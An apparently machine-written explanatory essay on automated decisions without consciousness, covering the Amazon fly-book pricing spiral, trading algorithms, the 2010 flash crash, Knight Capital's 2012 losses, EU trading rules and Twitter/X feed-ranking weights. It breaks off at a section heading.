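# Nonconscious decision-making in automated trading, recommendation and platform matching, and what it means for oversight

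## What does it mean to decide without being conscious?

Nonconscious decision-making is choosing one option from several through a process that involves no subjective experience. Computers now make many decisions this way. Trading programs buy and sell shares, recommender systems choose which posts and videos a person sees, and ride-hailing platforms assign drivers to passengers, usually without anyone looking at the individual choice. Philosophers ask what consciousness is and which tasks require it. Lawyers, regulators and engineers have the more practical concern of how people can supervise, examine and challenge choices that no person made individually.

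### A book about flies

A simple example comes from Amazon in April 2011. A researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he first took this for a joke. But both sellers were large and seemed legitimate, and the prices looked random, which suggested to him that a computer had set them. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices were near $2.8 million. He kept watching and worked out first that at least one price followed a formula, and then that both did.

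Once a day a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller named bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook's price rose to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If profnath starts at $100, bordeebook goes to $127.06, profnath to $126.84, and bordeebook to $161.17. A full round multiplies each price by 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.268, so after *n* rounds a price *P* becomes *P* × 1.268ⁿ. The prices grow without limit because the multiplier is greater than 1. If bordeebook's factor had been 1.001, the multiplier would have been 0.9993 and the same two programs would have slowly lowered the prices.

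In *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles writes that the price climbed from $199 to almost $24 million in ten days. At one round a day this cannot be right, because the price would have to grow about 119,000-fold, which takes 49 rounds, or seven weeks. Neither Eisen's post nor the report Hayles refers to, CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), mentions $199. Eisen watched the price for ten days, from 8 to 18 April. Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011) gives bordeebook's price on the day of discovery as $2,198,177.95, and ten rounds from there come within about $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93. The price may well have passed $199 at some point, but if the loop had always run at the same pace, that would have been around the end of February.

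Neither rule was foolish on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a markup to cover the cost of buying the book elsewhere once an order came in. But the sellers had not set a price ceiling. Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold pricing software, told CNN that a ceiling would have prevented the episode, and called its absence "a very basic mistake".

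On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. Somebody had evidently noticed an absurd price and changed it. The pricing rules seem to have stayed in place for at least a few more days. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was back up to $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN found it at $976.98 two days later. Profnath was no longer competing by the time The Register published *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011).

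### Deciding, deliberating and experiencing

It sounds odd to say that anything *decided* to ask $23.7 million for a book about flies. Much depends on the word. A decision, in the sense used from here on, is the selection of one option from several in a way that changes what happens. Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior*, a classic of organisation theory, speaks of "selection" in the same spirit, "without any implication of a conscious or deliberate process". A thermostat that switches on the boiler makes a decision in this thin sense. An automated decision is one whose outcome a computer procedure fixes without a person considering that case, as when a car-park barrier reads a number plate and stays shut. (European data-protection law has its own, narrower definition.)

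Deliberation also requires weighing reasons for and against the options before choosing. A bookseller who prices a rare book by hand deliberates when she considers the binding's condition, the number of other copies for sale and the customer who asked about it last month.

Consciousness is harder to define, partly because the word covers more than one concept. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the starting point for much of the later discussion, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) distinguishes two. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to have a toothache or to see red. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. For example, someone who knows that the shop closes at six can infer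 that she must leave now, pick up her coat, and tell her neighbour. Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

One of Block's examples shows how the two might separate. You are deep in conversation when, at noon, you realise that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, you experienced the noise all along, but only at noon could you think about it and act on it. His example of the opposite case builds on *blindsight*. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet they guess correctly about some of what is there when an experimenter prompts them. Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who knows without prompting that there is an X on the left, but has no visual experience of it. He does not claim that any such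 person exists.

Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, argues that the evidence does not support experience without access, and that the same data can be read in a way that keeps the two together. This dispute is about human brains, and the conceptual distinction is useful whichever side is right. Access concerns what a system does with information, so an investigator can hope to find out whether a system has it by studying how the system works. On Block's view, experience is not functional in this way, so no such study would directly settle whether a system has it. Bordeebook's program is a weak candidate even for access. It used a competitor's price in one multiplication, and nothing else in the program could use that price as a premise, for instance to conclude that no one pays millions for a textbook.

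A process is *nonconscious* when it runs without phenomenal consciousness. We call present-day machines nonconscious because we lack evidence that they have experiences, though this doesn't prove that they have none.

Deliberation and experience don't always occur together in ordinary life. A driver on her usual route sees brake lights and decides to brake without deliberating, though she is awake and experiencing the road. A chess program does nearly the reverse. It generates the legal moves and several rounds of replies, scores the positions at the end of each line, and plays the move whose line comes out best. This comparison is systematic and more thorough than most human players manage, but the program gives no sign of experience. The scores influence its choice of move, but it has no view about why winning matters, so whether it is weighing *reasons* depends on what we count as a reason.

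Two other capacities are easily confused with these. The first is being able to give reasons. The driver can say afterwards that the car in front was stopping, although she didn't put this into words at the time. The second is being answerable, which means that others may rightly demand an account from someone and hold them to it. If she hits the car in front, she has to answer for it whether or not she deliberated. The chess program can display the line it calculated, but nobody holds it to account for losing a game.

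### Where a mind may be missing

When people say "nobody decided this" about an automated outcome, they may mean that the system has no mind, that no person thought about the particular case, or that nobody in the organisation thought properly about the system at all. All three applied to some degree in the case of the fly book, and each calls for a different remedy.

Each of the two pricing programs multiplied a price by a stored number. Hayles counts much automated processing as cognition, though not as thought, but no one proposes that the programs consciously experienced repricing the book. Such experience probably would not have helped. Eisen became sure that a computer was setting the prices when the ratio between them returned to the same figure, but a bored clerk with a calculator and the same instructions could have produced identical prices. Though fully conscious, the clerk would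 have stopped the spiral only if he had also asked himself whether the result made sense and had permission to depart from the instructions.

In this case, no person considered whether $23,698,655.93 was a sensible price before it was listed. The reason was limited attention rather than speed. Each round took a day, with hours between one seller's price change and the other's, so a person had plenty of time to look. But Rosenman told CNN that a seller with more than 100 items cannot attend to each price by hand, and bordeebook was large enough to have received about 125,000 customer ratings in the previous year.

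The time available has since shrunk. According to Amazon's *Automate pricing*, the page for its current repricing tool, updates usually take less than 15 minutes. If two sellers without price ceilings each took 15 minutes to update a price, the 49 rounds from $199 to the peak would take about a day. Sellers can guard against this by setting a maximum price or letting Amazon keep the price from going far above recent levels. Amazon's instructions for software developers, *Manage automated pricing rules with SP-API*, call the minimum and maximum "price guardrails".

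The organisation is a more mixed case. Somebody at bordeebook, or at a firm that supplied its software, chose a markup of 27 per cent, quite possibly for the good commercial reason that Eisen suggests. Judging by the outcome, nobody asked what would happen if the competitor's price depended in turn on bordeebook's own. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes online poster retailers in the United Kingdom that formed a cartel and used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon. Their software was as mindless as bordeebook's, and a person need not have looked at any single price, but the retailers had thought about the result and wanted it. An investigator who looked only at the software might find little difference between the poster cartel and the fly book case, where nobody wanted the result.

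### Thinking about the policy instead of the case

The poster retailers had settled on a *policy*, a rule that fixes in advance what to do in each situation that may come up. A person can think hard about a policy without thinking about any of the cases it later applies to.

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that isolates this kind of thinking. Participants played sellers in two-firm markets that ran for 50 periods. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, and the cheaper seller made the sale. Before the market opened, each participant chose a starting price, a rule for adjusting the price after winning the last sale, another for after losing it, and an instruction for what to do if a rule would take the price above 10 or below 2. They had 67,068 distinct strategies to choose from and could not revise their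 choice until the game was over. All the deliberation therefore came before the first sale, and everything after that followed mechanically from the two participants' rules.

The experimenters then varied the dashboard. Some participants read a warning about price wars, some could consult a language model, and some chose from ready-made strategies. Most of these changes raised prices, and average prices were highest when the dashboard supplied a tit-for-tat strategy, which matches the rival's price. So even when a seller deliberates over the policy, the firm that designs the dashboard influences the result. That firm may itself benefit from high prices, for instance if it is a platform that takes a commission on each sale.

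Bordeebook's formula and the dashboard strategies are fixed rules. A person chose each step, and anyone who obtains the rule can read it. According to Hillenbrand and colleagues, such rule-based tools remain far more common in online retail than systems that learn. The developers of a learned model choose an objective and data, and a training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, which may number in the billions, until its outputs score well on the objective. A learned pricing model might estimate from past sales the number of copies *q*(*p*) that would sell at each price *p*, and then post the price that maximizes (*p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*), where *c* is the cost of a copy. Nobody wrote down the relation between price and demand that the model uses. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* gives the commercial case for adaptive software, which is that supply and demand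 keep shifting, so the best strategy needs constant recalculation.

This changes what people have to deliberate about. With the fixed rule, a manager who saw the number 1.270589 next to the competitor's 0.9983 could have found the fault with a pocket calculator. A learned model may have no line of code that sets out the policy, so its developers have to think about the goal, the training data and the outer limits, then test the model's output. If training continues after release, the policy can change without anyone choosing the change. In practice, systems mix the two kinds, and a learned model often works within fixed upper and lower limits.

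Hillenbrand and colleagues also let language models fill in the dashboard and compete with each other. "Reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, reached substantially higher prices than the human participants did, while models without that capability reached low ones. The intermediate steps at least resemble deliberation over a policy, with no person involved. Nothing in the pricing results indicates conscious experience, and it is unclear whether the steps weigh reasons or only appear to.

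People can think carefully about their own policy and still miss how it will interact with someone else's. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* reports that in local German petrol markets with two competing stations, margins rose by 28 per cent when both adopted pricing software, while local monopolists' prices did not change. As with the fly book, the effect appeared only where two programs could react to each other, so a review of either seller alone could easily have missed it.

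Oversight has traditionally had a simpler object. A manager asks an employee why she refused a refund, and an appeal court reads the lower court's reasons. Both practices assume that whoever decided had considered the case and can say what counted for and against. The employee's answer lets the manager check whether she looked at the right facts, and knowing she may have to answer gives her a motive to look at them. A long chain of multiplications fully explains why *The Making of a Fly* cost $23,698,655.93, but nobody had a reason for choosing that particular price. The two sellers could have given their reasons for the 27 per cent markup and the lack of a price ceiling, but neither they nor Amazon replied when CNN asked for comment.

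## How does a trading system decide, and where are the people?

The gap between choosing a policy and deciding a case is especially wide in financial markets. When a pension fund sells shares, a person usually decides to sell, and programs then make most of the remaining choices, such as how many shares to offer each minute and at what price. Some of these programs respond within millionths of a second, so nobody could consider each choice even if the firm wanted them to. People have most of their influence before trading starts and after something has gone wrong.

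### From an instruction to a trade

Suppose a fund manager decides to sell 240,000 shares. If she offers them all at once, she will run out of buyers at the current price and push the price down. She could ask a broker to find someone who will take the whole block, or have a trader enter orders by hand over the day. She could also use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sends them to the market over time.

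Her trader picks the algorithm and sets its parameters. A time-weighted program given four hours sells an even 1,000 shares a minute. A volume-weighted program follows the usual pattern of trading volume over the day, so if a fifth of the trading in those four hours normally comes in the first half hour, it sells a fifth of the order, 48,000 shares, in that half hour. A participation program reacts to trading as it happens. If *V* shares changed hands in the last minute and the target rate is *r*, it sells *r* × *V* shares in the next minute, and continues until the parent order is complete. At a rate of 10 per cent, it sells 500 shares after a minute in which 5,000 changed hands, and 5,000 after a minute in which 50,000 did. The trader can add other conditions, such as a minimum sale price.

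Before a child order leaves the firm, another program checks it against limits that people have set, such as its maximum size and distance from the market price. A router then picks an exchange, where a computer matches the order with those already waiting. The computer usually fills the order with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. Suppose one buyer bids 20.01 for 300 shares, a second bids the same price for 500 shares a millisecond later, and a third bids 20.00. An order to sell 600 shares at 20.00 or better then goes to the first two buyers, who get 300 each.

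| Stage | What people set | What a program settles |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What to sell, how much, and for what purpose | Often nothing |
| Execution | The algorithm, its target and any limits on time or price | The time, size and price of each child order |
| Risk check | The limits | Whether this order passes |
| Routing | The available exchanges and the criteria for choosing | Where this order goes |
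| Matching | The exchange's priority rule | Who trades with whom, and at what price |

The party on the other side of the trade is often a program too. Market makers offer to buy and to sell throughout the day and earn the difference between the two prices. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, writes that high-frequency trading firms had taken over this work on most venues by the late 2000s. These firms use programs that place and cancel orders in fractions of a second. The program also makes the decision in the first row of the table. People write the strategy and limit the position the program may build up, but nobody tells it to make a particular purchase or sale.

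### Too fast to approve

Trading systems need to be fast because their offers can go out of date. A market maker may be offering shares in an index fund at 100.02 when the price of the matching future jumps, making the offer too cheap. If another trader's order reaches the exchange before the market maker's cancellation, the market maker sells at a loss. Researchers have timed such races on the London Stock Exchange using message records that include the losers' failed orders. According to Aldridge's summary of their results, the races are frequent, last microseconds and make up a substantial share of trading volume. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of speed, but that delay is only about 1/700 of a person's reaction time.

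A firm can't simply choose to go slower. In the standard analysis, which Aldridge sets out as a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by investing in speed whatever its rival does, although both would keep more of their profits if neither invested. A market maker that had a person approve every cancellation would lose money each time the price moved. An exchange could remove the advantage of speed for everyone by collecting orders over a short interval and clearing them together at a single price. The Taiwan Stock Exchange did this until 2020, cutting the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. After it switched to continuous trading, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more efficient. Slowing a market down therefore has drawbacks, and even a five-second interval would give a person little time to think about an order.

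How much trading now involves algorithms depends on the definition. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), gives no percentage in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), but it calls professional trading without algorithms "an exception". High-frequency trading is a narrower category. The fund manager's sale of 240,000 shares over four hours, for example, is algorithmic but not especially fast. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, gives an exact, though old, count for one market. It uses records of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Over three ordinary days in May 2010, an average of 15 high-frequency accounts, out of more than 15,000 in the market, did 34 per cent of the trading.

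### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The next day, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Their staffs' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), starts its account at 2.32 p.m., when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Trading was already nervous because of the European debt crisis, and the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk by more than half since the morning. A New York Times report, quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), identified the company as Waddell & Reed and the supplier of the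 algorithm as Barclays Capital.

The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume and, according to the regulators' staffs, had no condition on price or time. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, it would sell 900 in the next. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts but, because they keep their holdings small, soon resold them, often to one another. If this reselling raised the volume to 20,000, the program would sell 1,800. The program sold more when volume rose, although the staffs point out that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb more sales.

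Whether such a loop grows depends on how many times other traders resell the program's contracts. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading within the minute, counting the sale itself and every resale. For each contract sold in this minute, the program then sells 0.09 × *m* more in the next. If *m* is 5, that is only 0.45 of a contract, so the effect dies away. Once *m* passes about 11, it is more than one contract, and the selling grows from minute to minute, as the price of the fly book did from day to day, until the 75,000 contracts run out. So the program could not have caused a spiral unless other traders passed the same contracts around many times.

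In the last seconds of the fall, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, and the price dropped 1.7 per cent. But they were not the only source of the extra volume. Kirilenko and colleagues found that total trading on 6 May was more than double its level on the previous three days, while high-frequency traders' share of it fell from 34 to 29 per cent.

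At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders and their programs could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. More buyers came in, and the price steadied and then climbed. On the official figures, the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or some 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the roughly six minutes until it finished at about 2:51, so it was selling at more than twice the earlier pace while the price was rising. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the program alone drove the price, and it fits the staffs' wider explanation that a large order met a market from which buyers had withdrawn.

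People played a bigger part in the second crisis, which hit individual shares. Many firms' systems had paused automatically so that traders and risk managers could assess whether the prices were data errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard of. These were sensible questions, but while people considered them, many firms offered fewer shares or withdrew, which reduced liquidity during the crash. Some went back to trading by hand and could keep up with only a few of their usual shares. Orders to sell at any price then ran into "stub quotes", placeholder bids that market makers post far below the market price when they don't expect to trade, and some shares sold for a penny. That evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices 60 per cent or more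 away from their level at 2.40, which repaired much of the damage.

Critics dispute parts of the official account. Flood's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* reported that Barclays, not Waddell & Reed, had executed the sale, and that the algorithm may have taken price into account. The market-data firm Nanex argued that the program never sent "marketable" orders, which trade at once against bids already waiting. If Nanex is right, the program only made offers that buyers came to accept, and it is harder to say that it pushed the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the large seller's sell orders were market orders, which take the best price available. According to WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, a later study by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin also supported the regulators' account.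 The researchers found odd delays in market data around the start of the crash, but could not yet tell whether these were a cause or a symptom.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price in the same way during the crash as before it, a finding the official summary leaves out. They selected 16 high-frequency accounts by their behaviour on the three earlier days and compared their holdings with the price second by second. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 for sale. Slower market makers behaved differently during the crash. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show what caused the fall. It is also not fully independent of the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators' staffs had relied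 partly on an early version of the paper. But if the finding is right, an investigator looking for a malfunction among the fastest programs would not have found one.

The main human choice came at 2.32. The same company had earlier sold a similar number of contracts by combining manual orders with several algorithms that took price, time and volume into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the 2010 sale took 20 minutes. The New York Times reported that officials could only guess that the company had been in a hurry because it was already late in the trading day.

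### Crashes that last a second

A person can notice a problem and switch off a program within twenty minutes. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for market events too fast for anyone to do this. They searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for runs of at least ten price changes in the same direction, adding up to more than 0.8 per cent, within a second and a half. They counted 18,520 of these crashes and spikes (Hayles, in her essay on trading algorithms, gives 18,530). For comparison, they say a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in trouble. They concluded that on shorter timescales the market becomes an all-machine system that behaves in its own way.

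A series of prices doesn't show who was trading, though. One big sell order filled against a thin list of bids will also produce ten falling prices in a few milliseconds, whether a program or a person placed it. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes similar events largely to such orders, which American rules allow traders to send to several exchanges at once. So the count is good evidence that prices often move too fast for anyone to intervene, but weaker evidence that groups of interacting programs are the cause.

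### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through a program that kept executing orders that had already been filled. Lack of time was not the main problem. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router cut parent orders into child orders, as in the example above. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 its programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. They meant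 to delete Power Peg, but a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so the server kept sending child orders. In 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

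People had several chances to stop this. From 8.01 that morning, before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff didn't generally read them, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raise an alarm or block further orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The technical team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

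The staff were consciously deliberating, but under pressure and with a mistaken idea of where the fault lay. Written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system would have let them stop the losses before looking for the cause, but they had none. The SEC also notes that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the accident. An automatic block on new orders at a firm-wide limit would have contained it without anyone having to understand it.

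Knight had received a warning of sorts the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Designing for limited attention

Stories like these have made high-frequency trading a favourite example in media theory. Some theorists write about a "missing half-second" between an event and a person's awareness of it, and argue that computers now act on people within that gap. On this view, the market now operates entirely outside human awareness.

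Beverungen and Lange (2018), in *Cognition in High-frequency Trading*, challenge it. They take from Hayles the idea that consciousness has costs, and argue that traders know about these costs, work around them, and develop kinds of awareness suited to markets in which they cannot follow each event. They also describe the algorithms as necessarily "stupid", and see this, along with competition between firms, as a limit on full automation. The stupidity is easy to see in the trading itself. A program that has to answer within microseconds has little time for calculation. During the flash crash, traders asked whether the data was bad or whether there was news they had not heard, but many of these programs did not take in the information needed to consider such questions.

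Their argument is a convincing correction, since the risk manager who sets a limit in the morning does influence a trade that takes microseconds in the afternoon. But it describes what traders try to do. Knight's staff, who were watching the right account, lacked the tools and instructions to use what they saw. Arrangements for sharing attention between people and programs can be good or bad, and European regulators have tried to specify some of the details.

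### What European supervisors ask for

The main EU law on trading is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), and a technical standard, RTS 6, spells out firms' duties. The ESMA briefing of February 2026 is non-binding guidance on how national supervisors should apply these binding rules.

Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. ESMA applies this definition even when a trader has to approve each order, because the program has still determined the parameters. The definition excludes routers that only choose an exchange, and programs that only point out an opportunity to a trader who then places the order without algorithmic help. Algorithmic trading is therefore a wider category than automated decisions in the sense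 used here, which no person considers case by case, because it includes orders that a trader may think hard about before approving. The wide definition makes sense for supervisors, since a firm could otherwise escape the rules by having someone click to approve each order.

ESMA's advice on pre-trade controls follows a review that began after a Citigroup trader's input error caused a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. The advice distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops any order beyond a set limit, and traders may not override it on their own authority or get round it by splitting the order. Changing the limit requires a review involving the firm's risk and compliance staff. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold but lets them go ahead. ESMA recommends that going ahead take some effort, such as retyping the order.

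Firms must also apply their limits to both the parent order and each child order. If a program splits a customer's order to sell 10,000 shares into child orders of 100, each child order passes a limit of 500 shares, even if the program keeps sending them after the customer's order is filled. A running total stops the program after the hundredth child order. Knight's old counter did this until the firm moved it.

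Both the responsible trader and a separate risk function must monitor the algorithm in real time. ESMA does not accept the head of the trading desk as independent, and it doubts that an IT department has the authority to challenge a trader. The firm also remains responsible for algorithms it buys or rents, so a company in Waddell & Reed's position could not shift responsibility to its supplier if these rules applied to it. ESMA expects firms to help set the limits instead of relying on the supplier's.

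These controls might not have prevented the flash crash. The selling program did not exceed its 75,000 contracts, and each small order may well have been close to the market price at the time. The trouble came from the combination of one firm's orders and everyone else's reactions. ESMA's suggestion that comes closest to addressing this is that firms measure the effect of their own orders on the market during the day and adjust their limits accordingly, which it calls good practice. The required stress test checks whether a firm's systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months, but the selling program had no difficulty handling volume.

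Firms must test an algorithm before they use it and again after any material change. ESMA says they should consider a new test when they retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations, each too minor to trigger a test, can together change what the model does. A firm could miss this if it compares each version only with the previous one.

According to ESMA, some firms now use neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm turns into orders, often with no human intervention. ESMA wants firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set pre-trade limits. The EU's AI Act does not currently list algorithmic trading among its high-risk uses, so most of the regulatory pressure comes from the trading rules. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms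 work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions, but it doesn't specify what counts as an adequate explanation when a model has no readable rule.

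## How does a recommender choose what people see?

Prices move too fast for a person at a trading firm to approve each order. On a social-media feed, the main obstacle to human approval is the number of choices. A recommender builds a feed whenever someone opens the app. According to an account Twitter (now X) published in 2023, its recommender ran about 5 billion times a day and took less than 1.5 seconds per run on average. At one second per feed, a person would need about 158 years to check one day's output.

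X is the best-documented example. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes that no other major social network has published parts of its recommendation code.

### From 500 million posts to one feed

In 2023 Twitter users posted roughly 500 million tweets a day. When someone opened the app, the system first collected about 1,500 candidate tweets, on average half from accounts she followed and half from accounts she didn't. For the first half, a model called Real Graph estimated how likely she was to interact with each author, and the system included more tweets from authors with higher estimates. It found the other half using the behaviour of people with similar interests. One method, SimClusters, grouped users into 145,000 communities, ranging from a few thousand friends of friends to the hundreds of millions interested in pop culture,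 and linked each tweet to the communities where it was popular.

A tweet that missed this first cut never received a full score, even if the user would have enjoyed it. Twitter admitted that one of the models used for the cut, a fairly simple statistical formula for ranking tweets from followed accounts, had last been trained several years earlier. Engineers had presumably thought about the formula once, and it had kept selecting tweets since then.

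In the second stage, a neural network with about 48 million parameters estimated how likely the user was to take each of ten actions, such as liking the tweet or replying to it. Brigadir and Boykis explain in *Awesome Twitter Algo*, their annotated guide to the code, that the simpler model ran first to save computing. The system then combined the ten probabilities into a score for each tweet and sorted the tweets by score. Further rules filtered the list and kept it varied, and a last step mixed in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

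Twitter trained the network continuously on users' likes, retweets and replies, so their responses influenced its later predictions. The system's earlier choices also influenced those predictions, because users could respond only to tweets they saw.

### A score for each post

The third step needs only a short formula:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The sum runs over all the predicted actions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the 2023 weights after a revision, among them 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose the network gives post A, a holiday photo, a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply. Post B, a complaint about cyclists, gets 4 per cent and 3 per cent. If we ignore the other actions:

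- Post A: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185
- Post B: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.425

Post B ranks first, although the user is more than twice as likely to like post A. Post A would rank first if a reply counted for less than three times as much as a like.

People at Twitter chose that ratio, and they changed it quickly. CSMaP, a social-media research centre at New York University, reproduces a reading of the code from the day of its release in which a reply counts as much as 27 retweets. In Landian News's figures, a reply counts as much as 13.5, probably because somebody halved the weight in between. In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that Twitter had already updated the file once since the release. He also points out that the formula was not in the code, because engineers adjust the weights so often that they store them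 separately. Twitter had to publish the weights in addition to the code.

The weights alone can't show whether controversial posts systematically outrank agreeable ones. That would also take data on what the network predicts and what people post. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an unofficial guide, infers that they do from the high value of replies, but people also reply to congratulate a friend or answer a question. The formula multiplies each weight by a prediction about one particular user. Ten thousand existing likes may influence that prediction but don't enter the sum directly, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat a weight as an exchange rate between reactions that a post has already received.

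### What X has published since

The 2023 release left out the trained models and the data, so outsiders could not run the system to find out why a tweet had reached a particular person. X published code for a new system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The new system ranks every post with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, adapted from the Grok language model. This release did not include the weights. Readers could tell that a reply counted in a post's favour and a block against it, but not how strongly, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. In May, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) added a version of the pipeline that outsiders could run from start to finish.

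X then published the weights on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that the company is withholding them because spammers could use them to avoid detection.

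JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the August code in the most detail. It is an unsigned blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, so its finer points need some caution, but its weight for copying a link matches Antipov's. The new model makes about sixty predictions per post, up from ten in the old one. A like still has a weight of 0.5, while a reply now has 5 and copying a link 20. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004. Narayanan had been glad to see no sign that the 2023 formula predicted whether people would pause while scrolling, because people slow down to stare at trashy posts they would never share.

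A predicted report to the moderators has a weight of −234, which the system multiplies by the predicted chance of a report. Reports are rare, and a chance of one in 10,000 takes only 0.0234 off the score. Some readers had concluded from the weight alone that one report cancels 468 likes. According to JOPR's account of comments in the code, the weights also allow for how common each action is, so a large weight doesn't by itself mean that X cares a great deal about the action.

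The system then adjusts the sum. It multiplies a stranger's post by 0.75. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent. When the user and an author follow each other, the reply weight for the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20. With the August weights, post A from our example scores 0.10 and post B 0.17, so B still ranks first. But if A comes from a friend who follows the user back and B from a stranger, A scores 0.25 and B about 0.13. Post A, the photo, now ranks first, although the predictions about the user are the same.

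### What people decide in advance

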